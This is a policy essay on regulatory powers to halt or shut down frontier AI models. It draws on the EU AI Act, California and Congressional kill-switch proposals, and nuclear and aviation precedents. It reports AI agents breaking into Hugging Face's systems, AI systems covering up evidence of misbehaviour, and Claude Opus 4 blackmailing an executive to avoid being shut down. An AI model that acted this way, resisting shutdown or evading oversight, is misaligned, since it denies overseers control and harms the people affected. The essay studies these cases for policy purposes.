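The European Union's AI Act already contains a legal version of this arrangement. It puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning risk to health, safety, fundamental rights or society on a scale that the most capable models could cause. Reasonably foreseeable harm counts even if it has not happened. By default, a model falls into this class if training it took more than 10^25 calculations.

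Article 90 allows a panel of independent scientists to alert the European Commission's AI Office if it suspects that a model poses a concrete and identifiable risk across the Union. Article 92 then allows the AI Office to evaluate the model or appoint experts to do so, and the Commission to demand access to the model and its source code. Article 93 allows the Commission to ask the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to enforce these articles since 2 August 2026.

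The Commission can demand measures to reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation has given rise to "serious and substantiated concern". A recall is the most drastic measure but has the vaguest condition, because the article sets only the general requirement that the step be necessary and appropriate. A developer could still argue in the EU's courts that a recall was out of proportion to the evidence, and judges might well expect at least a serious and substantiated concern.

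The Commission can also open talks with a developer before acting, and if the developer offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make that offer binding. That would turn an if-then commitment, which the company could otherwise rewrite, into a legal duty. However, the Act does not cover research and testing before a model goes on the market, so the Commission probably could not have used the Act against the unreleased research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

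### California's proposed shutdown power

California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut down their models. Newsom agreed with the bill's author that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" but objected to the bill's design. SB 53, the successor he signed in 2025, was less demanding. The staff of the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee wrote that one version would require developers to disclose whether they could shut a model down but would not require them to keep that ability.

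Newsom changed his mind after the break-ins of 2026. In September he ordered state agencies to recommend how the law could require a "kill switch", according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The agencies' report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, appeared on 18 November. Under its main proposals, listed in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state rather than the companies would set baseline safety standards. Developers would need independently verified procedures for containing and shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.

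News accounts differ on when the emergency power would apply. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* describes a power that would apply when companies refuse to contain a system that has gone wrong. *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, from the UAE newspaper Al Bayan, describes a wider power. The developer would have to contain the problem first, and the state would step in if there was an imminent catastrophic threat, such as a danger to life or a major cyberattack, and the developer was unable or unwilling to act.

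The difference would have mattered in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI did not know that they were attacking anyone, so it had not refused to stop them, and a state that could act only after a refusal could not have ordered a halt. Even under the wider version, officials would have needed to hear of the earlier warning signs in time to act.

The law's drafters will also have to decide what officials must be sure of, and how sure they must be. State law currently defines a catastrophic risk as a single event that could kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in theft or damage. If the drafters kept that definition, the theft of four private code repositories would fall far short of it, although officials could argue that the same agents might have done something much worse. A test result could count only if it showed that harm on this scale was close. A gradual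 build-up of dangerous abilities would probably never meet that condition.

According to Al Bayan, a shutdown order would stay in force while a company challenged it in court, much like the NRC's immediately effective orders. But if a court took three months to find that the order was a mistake, the company would lose three months of business. A fair AI law would need an early review of the evidence, like the one a reactor's owner can request.

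The report treats a full shutdown as a last resort and acknowledges that models already running on independent outside servers would be hard to disable. For other models, developers would prepare with their cloud providers to stop training, disable agents or cut off access. Independent testers would check regularly that a model could not resist these measures or copy itself elsewhere. A regulator could then choose a measure that fits the problem.

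California's shutdown power was still only a recommendation in early December. Legislators can propose bills from 7 December, and the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, promised to work quickly with them to put "real shutdown authority into law". A ballot initiative summarised by the California Legislative Analyst's Office instead proposed requiring developers to notify a new state commission before expanding an AI system's capabilities. The commission could delay the expansion in limited circumstances and issue emergency orders against imminent catastrophic harm.

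### Proposals in Congress

Several members of Congress want a federal version. The most specific bill is the AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced on 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face break-in. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the Department of Homeland Security would require the largest developers to keep the ability to shut down their systems. After a serious incident, the department could order a slowdown or shutdown once it had consulted the Commerce Department and intelligence officials.

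A company that defied an emergency order would face a penalty of $20 million a day, or $600 million for a month. That is under 1% of what Anthropic raised by selling shares in November, so a company might decide it was cheaper to pay than to stop, at least for a while. The bill was still in committee in late November, and it will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the session ends on 3 January.

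On 19 November Lieu's colleagues Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of another bipartisan bill, the SAFE AI Act, which would allow the government to stop a model that posed "a serious and immediate danger" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The sponsors were still collecting advice on the wording. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were working on a duty of care for AI companies and a power to block unsafe models. Their draft would also have overridden state AI laws.

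The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of one proposed federal framework, points out that Congress can cancel state laws at once, while a federal regulator needs years before it can do its job. Cancelling the state laws could therefore leave a period when neither set of rules is working. Some House members now favour a federal minimum that leaves stricter state laws in place, which would avoid this gap.

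Amodei has moved from voluntary promises to asking for binding ones. In June he proposed that the government have the power to block the release of models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, extended that power to the training of models whose safeguards lag behind their abilities, which would be an if-then commitment that the developer could not rewrite.

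He also proposed a halt that requires no finding. A developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors, and the regulator could extend the wait, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Like the FDA's 30 days, this gives people time to look for a hazard before they have evidence of one, without accusing the developer of anything. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version on itself. The wait might be too short to find a well-hidden problem, but it would avoid a dispute over whether to stop.

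Some critics want a halt first and the conditions later. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar propose that companies suspend work on advanced AI until a new federal department has set safety requirements, and that superintelligence be banned for good. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reported Casar's argument that slowing down is not enough. Their plan would prevent anyone from building a dangerous model while officials are still writing the tests. But Congress would have to accept all the drawbacks of a halt at the outset, based on an argument about future systems, and halts of that kind have been the hardest to win. Regulators would also have to decide when an AI had become superintelligent, a difficulty that TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* raises.

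### How written triggers fail

A diesel generator in 2026 does much the same job as one in 1975, so a limit written then can still make sense. AI changes faster, and a limit can soon become too loose. The AI Kill Switch Act covers only systems that cost over $100 million in computing to train and that earned at least $500 million in the previous year. If the cost of training a model of a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, a model as capable as one that costs $300 million today would cost $100 million next year, and the law would not cover it even though it was no safer. A limit can also become too strict. Once anyone can download a model with a certain ability, halting one company's product for having that ability protects few people.

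Lawmakers can partly deal with this by letting a regulator update the numbers. The European Commission, for example, may change the AI Act's calculation threshold without a new law. But frequent changes weaken the main advantage of a written rule, because companies will reopen the argument each time, and by then some of them will have a product at stake.

Who writes and revises the condition matters at least as much as what it contains.

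| Rule | Condition for acting | Who can change the condition |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor's limiting condition | Named equipment fails or a reading passes its limit | The NRC, at the owner's request and after public notice |
| Clinical hold | Unreasonable risk, or too little data to judge it | The FDA, by changing its regulations |
| Developer's if-then commitment | Tests find a named ability or cannot rule it out | The developer |
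| EU AI Act, Article 93 | A systemic risk, or a breach of the developer's duties | EU legislators |
| California's proposal | An imminent catastrophic threat that the developer has not contained | The state legislature, if it adopts the power |

AI developers have used their freedom to change their own rules. About a week before it applied its stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed its security standard so that it no longer had to keep the most sophisticated insiders from stealing the model. In April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to relax its own requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Either change may have been sensible. The NRC also loosens limits, and longer diesel repairs may be safe, but a reactor's owner has to convince the NRC before a limit is changed.

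Passing a law may not solve this, because a developer that is legally required to have a safety framework can still choose lenient thresholds. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, state and foreign AI laws have converged on requiring developers to write and update such a framework. The Institute for Security and Technology found a similar weakness in the federal proposal it examined. There is no agreed way to measure loss of control or even dangerous cyber ability, and the government's testing body would develop the methods together with the companies it would be measuring. Several of the proposal's duties also depended on the term "severe risk", which it did not define. Companies know their models best, and the NRC also relies on reactor owners for data, but the NRC has its own engineers who can tell when a proposed limit is too generous.

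A condition that is easy to check can also miss the hazard. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, though smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. The AI Kill Switch Act has a more striking gap, because it covers only systems that a company offers to others and incidents outside "structured testing". The break-in that prompted the bill began inside a test and mostly involved a model that OpenAI had never offered to anyone, so the department might have had no power over it. The sponsors presumably, and reasonably, wanted to avoid punishing developers for finding problems in the laboratory, but a better exemption would cover only tests that stay inside the laboratory.

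Reactor owners have had the same trouble with measurable limits. Licences commonly allow a plant to keep running with up to one gallon a minute of leakage from an unknown source. The Davis-Besse plant stayed well under that limit while acid was eating through its reactor's lid.

The NRC can also suspend a licence over a potential hazard that its agreed conditions don't cover. It used this power to stop five reactors in 1979, none of which had broken a limiting condition that mentioned computer programs. An AI regulator could similarly combine precise thresholds for the dangers it knows how to test with a broader power for those it did not foresee. When it used the broader power, it would have no agreed condition to cite, so it would have to convince judges and politicians of the danger case by case, as the FAA's staff would have had to do with their forecast for the 737 MAX.

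## Who could make a hidden hazard believable to outsiders?

If an AI regulator had to prove an unforeseen danger, most of the evidence would be inside the company it wanted to stop. Hatheway (2026) notes in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, a commentary on federal testing plans, that private owners hold nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power and that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight to companies. An outsider who obtained the evidence might therefore lack the computing power or staff to check it.

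A developer that finds a hazard risks losing sales and facing lawsuits, so it has reasons to hide the finding or not to look. Companies can do either while following every formal procedure. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research on Japan's nuclear industry before Fukushima, where "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge let serious safety problems persist.

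Outsiders may also suspect exaggeration, because a developer that calls its model too dangerous to release is advertising how capable it is. Suppose people think there is a 10% chance that a new model has a serious hazard. If developers would issue a warning 90% of the time when the hazard is real and 30% of the time when it is not, a warning should raise people's estimate to 25%. If a warning cost so many sales that only 5% of developers with a safe model would issue one, the estimate should rise to 67%. Airbus was easy to believe in 2025 partly because its warning was about its own aircraft and was expensive to issue.

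Few people who warn of a hazard give up much by doing so, but near-miss reports, independent tests, whistleblowers and public demonstrations can each give outsiders evidence besides the warning itself.

### Near misses that pilots report

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. About six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same ridge. United warned its own pilots but had no established way to warn TWA's.

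The FAA started a national reporting scheme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA, which cannot punish them, took over the scheme in 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics send reports to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which has received more than two million. NASA's analysts may call the reporter with questions, then remove the names and warn the FAA or the manufacturer if they see a hazard. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days, but the waiver does not cover crimes or accidents.

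Because reporting is voluntary, nobody can use these reports to calculate how often a problem happens. NASA does not investigate most reports and cannot order anyone to act. The system is most useful for showing when unconnected crews are making the same mistake.

A similar reporting system for AI would have trouble keeping its reporters anonymous. Thousands of pilots fly the same type of aircraft, but only a handful of companies build frontier models, so a detailed report could identify the company and perhaps the team even without names. The company also holds the logs that would confirm the report, and an AI agent may have tampered with them. METR warned in October 2026 that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and recommended guarding monitoring tools as closely as other critical security systems.

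### The Davis-Besse score

The NRC's Accident Sequence Precursor programme, which began in 1979, estimates how likely it was that an event that caused no harm at a nuclear plant would have led to reactor core damage. Analysts enter the faults that the plant actually had into a computer model of that plant and estimate the chance that the remaining safeguards would also have failed. The NRC calls an event a precursor if the chance of core damage was at least one in a million, and a significant precursor if it was at least one in 1,000.

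In 2004 the NRC scored the corroded lid at Davis-Besse at about six in 1,000 for the year before the shutdown. The analysts counted the cracked nozzles and the cavity together with other faults, including a screen that debris could have clogged, which would have cut off the recirculation of emergency cooling water. In simplified form, the calculation is:

added chance of core damage = chance that the lid gives way × chance that emergency cooling then fails

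The NRC analyzed leaks of several sizes, but a simpler example with invented numbers shows how the faults combine. If the lid has a 3% chance of giving way and cooling then has a 20% chance of failing, the chance of both is six in 1,000. With a sound cooling system that failed only once in 100 times, the chance would be three in 10,000, too low to count as a significant precursor.

The score lets people compare a hole in a lid with a fire or a power failure. The NRC's usual benchmark for core damage is one in 10,000 per reactor per year, and Davis-Besse's score of six in 1,000 was 60 times that. A 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama scored about one in five. Such comparisons help legislators who cannot judge the engineering. But a sceptic can answer that Davis-Besse would still have escaped core damage 994 times out of 1,000, and that the score depends on the model's assumptions.

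The programme could not have closed Davis-Besse, because analysts could not assess the risk from a cavity that nobody had found. They also published their result more than two years after the discovery. A similar analysis for AI would lack inputs as well. For example, estimating how likely OpenAI's agents were to reach Hugging Face's users with malicious code, given that the agents had already changed code in a private repository, would require failure rates for the remaining defences, which nobody has.

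### Reporting within 15 days or 48 hours

California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The expert panel that advised Governor Newsom in November recommended cutting the 15-day deadline to 48 hours and widening the range of reportable incidents, according to CalMatters.

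Events at OpenAI over the summer suggest what the change would do. If the law had covered the suspicious activity that OpenAI's staff traced to a test on 27 June, a 15-day limit would have expired on 12 July, during the attack on Hugging Face. A 48-hour limit would have expired on 29 June, 12 days before the attack began. For the agents' takeover of an internal service, which OpenAI found on 5 July, the 15-day limit would have expired on 20 July, the day the company linked the attack to its own agents, and the 48-hour limit on 7 July, the day it resumed the tests.

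OpenAI could plausibly have argued that it had nothing to report on either occasion. Under SB 53, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer counts only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A shorter deadline would therefore have achieved little without a wider definition of an incident. A shorter deadline would also bring in more half-understood reports, since two days is rarely enough to learn what an agent did.

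*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later policy, because governments may entrench bad rules if they act early and leave society exposed if they wait. But SB 53 keeps incident reports out of public records requests, and California will publish only anonymised annual summaries, beginning in 2027. Officials might learn of a hazard in time to act, but voters and legislators would have to trust the officials.

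### Who picks the auditor

California is also building a public system of independent testing. In September Newsom told agencies to fast-track two new laws, according to Random Lengths News. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. SB 813 creates a framework for independent verification organisations, which would assess models for safety and risk. Under the version that the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee analysed before Newsom signed it, a new state commission would write the standards that auditors apply and set procedures for removing auditors from the registry.

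A registered auditor may still want to please the company it audits. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors were "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI laboratories in order to keep working with them. The governor's panel suggested that the state should license auditors and consider assigning them to companies, rather than letting companies hire their own.

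Good evidence from another industry supports assigning auditors to companies instead of letting companies hire them. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in Gujarat, India, where factories had hired and paid their own pollution auditors. These auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. The assigned auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit, and the factories cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much the assignment alone achieved.

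Anyone with the right instrument can measure what comes out of a chimney, but an AI auditor needs the developer's cooperation throughout. The AI evaluator METR relies on donors, and raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August, so a laboratory's influence over it comes mainly from controlling access. Even an auditor assigned by the state would need to stay on good terms with the laboratory unless the state also guaranteed access.

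The people able to do this work also belong to a small field. Since contributing to the Carnegie report, one member of its writing group has joined Anthropic and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. These moves show how hard it would be to find qualified auditors with no ties to the companies, though they are not evidence of bias.

### Evaluators inside the laboratories

In September Anthropic promised outside evaluators the same access as employees, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised "employee-like access". The two companies have since followed through to different degrees.

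According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR employees had company computers, office space and access to internal systems. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes but can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly dispute without revealing what they cover. Other evaluators get less. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing a chapter of Anthropic's latest risk report, needs the company's approval to publish.

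Anthropic compared its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which examiners work permanently inside the largest banks, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). But bank examiners work for the government, and a bank can neither choose them nor make them leave, whereas METR's staff are there because Anthropic invited them.

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. A team of six from Apollo Research will spend four months assessing whether models try to subvert OpenAI's controls, according to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026). METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will review OpenAI's own tests for misaligned behaviour, and Goodfire will examine what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

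Apollo can talk freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance, and none of the four organisations can read the company's internal messages, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to widen the arrangements. Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, though Apollo can say if OpenAI refuses to confirm it. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the agreements but objected that none of them covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. For a regulator considering a halt, that may be the most useful question an outsider could answer.

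Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI had also asked in September for time to fix problems before assessors publish them. Security researchers give software makers the same kind of time, because early publication can help attackers. But the public may then hear of a hazard only once it is no longer a reason to halt the technology.

Reviewers have contradicted the companies they depend on for access. In May METR (2026) reviewed a report in which Anthropic argued that the risks from using AI to automate its own research were low enough. METR found that the report did not adequately support this claim, and that a staff survey Anthropic cited was too small and too loosely worded to be much evidence about the risk. NPR found that after METR's November review of the next report, people in the field worried about how far AI was speeding up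 the company's work, and some called for new regulation. Outsiders would have had little reason to believe the reassurance or the worry if it had come only from Anthropic or its rivals.

Access does not guarantee reliable results. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the outside team that spent six days at OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in had so much material that it handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement it considered significantly worse than that of human researchers. Testers may also see a version that the public never gets. Britain's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 after six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute could not verify the final safeguards, as Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) points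 out. The public therefore had only the company's word that the safeguards now worked.

### Whistleblowers

A whistleblower helped to shut down three reactors in Connecticut that had not had an accident. In the early 1990s George Galatis, an engineer at Northeast Utilities, noticed that the Millstone 1 reactor was moving its whole core of hot fuel into a storage pool during refuelling, in a way its licence did not allow. His company was slow to respond, and in 1995 he petitioned the NRC. Time put him on its cover in March 1996. NRC inspectors found many other departures from the plant's design documents, and by that spring all three Millstone reactors were shut down. The NRC would not let any restart without a vote of its commissioners. Two restarted, in 1998 and 1999, but Millstone 1 never did.

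Galatis could point to a written licence, and inspectors could compare it with what the plant was doing. An AI researcher who thinks a model is dangerous usually has no such document. William Saunders, a former OpenAI employee, testified at a Senate hearing (Hendrix, 2024, in *Transcript*) that for long periods hundreds of the company's engineers could have bypassed its controls and stolen its most advanced models. Congress passed no law in response, and senators had no inspectors to send to check his claim.

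AI insiders have had more effect on the rules about speaking up. In May 2024 Vox published documents showing that people who left OpenAI could lose shares they had already earned if they criticised the company, and OpenAI soon dropped the terms. In June 2025 an expert group working for Newsom recommended protecting whistleblowers (Bloomberg Law, *California AI Panel Calls for More Disclosure From Developers*, 2025), and SB 53 introduced protections that autumn. In 2026 researchers left Anthropic with public warnings, and within days the company promised to embed evaluators. The warnings may have influenced that promise, though the break-ins were an equally good reason for it.

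SB 53 protects employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents when they report a concern to the attorney general, a federal authority or someone in the company with the power to address it. They must reasonably believe that the developer's conduct poses a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or that it breaks the Act. The November panel wants to extend this protection to contractors and former employees.

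Outside evaluators are missing from the list of people an employee can safely turn to. By October OpenAI had fired three safety researchers who had been closely involved with the outside inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in. It said they had violated its policies on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were fired for how they had communicated with evaluators. Balesni said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed his account, and no outsider has established what the three shared. Even if the company was right, embedded evaluators will learn less if staff think that talking to them is dangerous.

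Whistleblowers can be wrong, bitter or ignorant of what other teams know. A company can also dismiss a true disclosure as an employee's grievance, and secrecy rules may keep the employee from releasing documents that support the disclosure.

### Staged demonstrations

In 2007 engineers at the Idaho National Laboratory staged an attack on a diesel generator weighing about 27 tons. They sent commands that repeatedly disconnected it from the grid and reconnected it out of step, until it shook, smoked and broke. CNN broadcast the video that September. Some people in the power industry objected that a real attacker would need detailed knowledge of the site and its protective equipment, but the video was clear evidence that digital commands had wrecked a large machine.

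AI demonstrations rarely cause damage, so more of the argument is about how the test was set up. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) describes a test in which a model managed a fictional company's email. The model learned that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut it down that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose the affair in 96% of runs. The researchers had deliberately left the model few other ways to protect itself, and they knew of no such blackmail in real use.

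Critics say that such tests prove less than the headlines imply. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield and colleagues compared research on scheming AI with studies from the 1960s and 1970s in which researchers claimed to have taught apes language. They found that both relied on striking anecdotes, weak comparison conditions, and descriptions that assumed humanlike motives. If researchers keep trying scenarios until a model misbehaves, they show that the behaviour is possible, but not how often it would happen in ordinary use.

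This case is harder to dismiss as the model only playing along. When Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test, the model blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which its output described the situation as real, and in 6.5% of those in which its output described it as a test. The scenario was still artificial, and a model's stated belief may not drive its behaviour.

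A demonstration would be more persuasive if a sceptic chose the scenario beforehand and the researchers published every run. These steps would also help allay the suspicion that a developer is staging a danger to advertise its product.

### Doing the work of an accident

A crash proves that something is wrong, draws attention, points to a particular machine or operator, and makes delay look reckless while similar machines are still running.

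| Arrangement | Proof | Attention | Attribution | Urgency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-miss reports | Good for a repeated pattern, weaker for one report | Low, because most reports are confidential | Good if the maker must report, poor if names come off | Only if the reporting deadline is short |
| Independent tests | Strongest, if testers have real access | Mostly among specialists | Good, because testers know which model they tested | Low without an agreed limit |
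| Whistleblowers | Weak until someone checks the documents | High | Good for the company, less so for the technical cause | High if the hazard is current |
| Public demonstrations | Good for what is possible, poor for how likely it is | High | Weak if the set-up might be to blame | Low, because nobody is in danger |

These entries are judgements drawn from a few cases. Millstone suggests how the arrangements can work together. Galatis made the accusation, a magazine drew attention to it, and government inspectors proved it. People have made accusations about AI too, and these have drawn attention. Outside testers also examine AI systems, but only by invitation, and they report their findings to the public and the company, not to an official who can order a halt.

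Urgency is the hardest to replace, because a hazard that has been present for months looks as though it can wait another week. The FDA's 30-day wait before a new drug trial addresses this by giving the regulator a deadline. SB 53 sets a deadline for developers to report an incident, but none for the state to respond.
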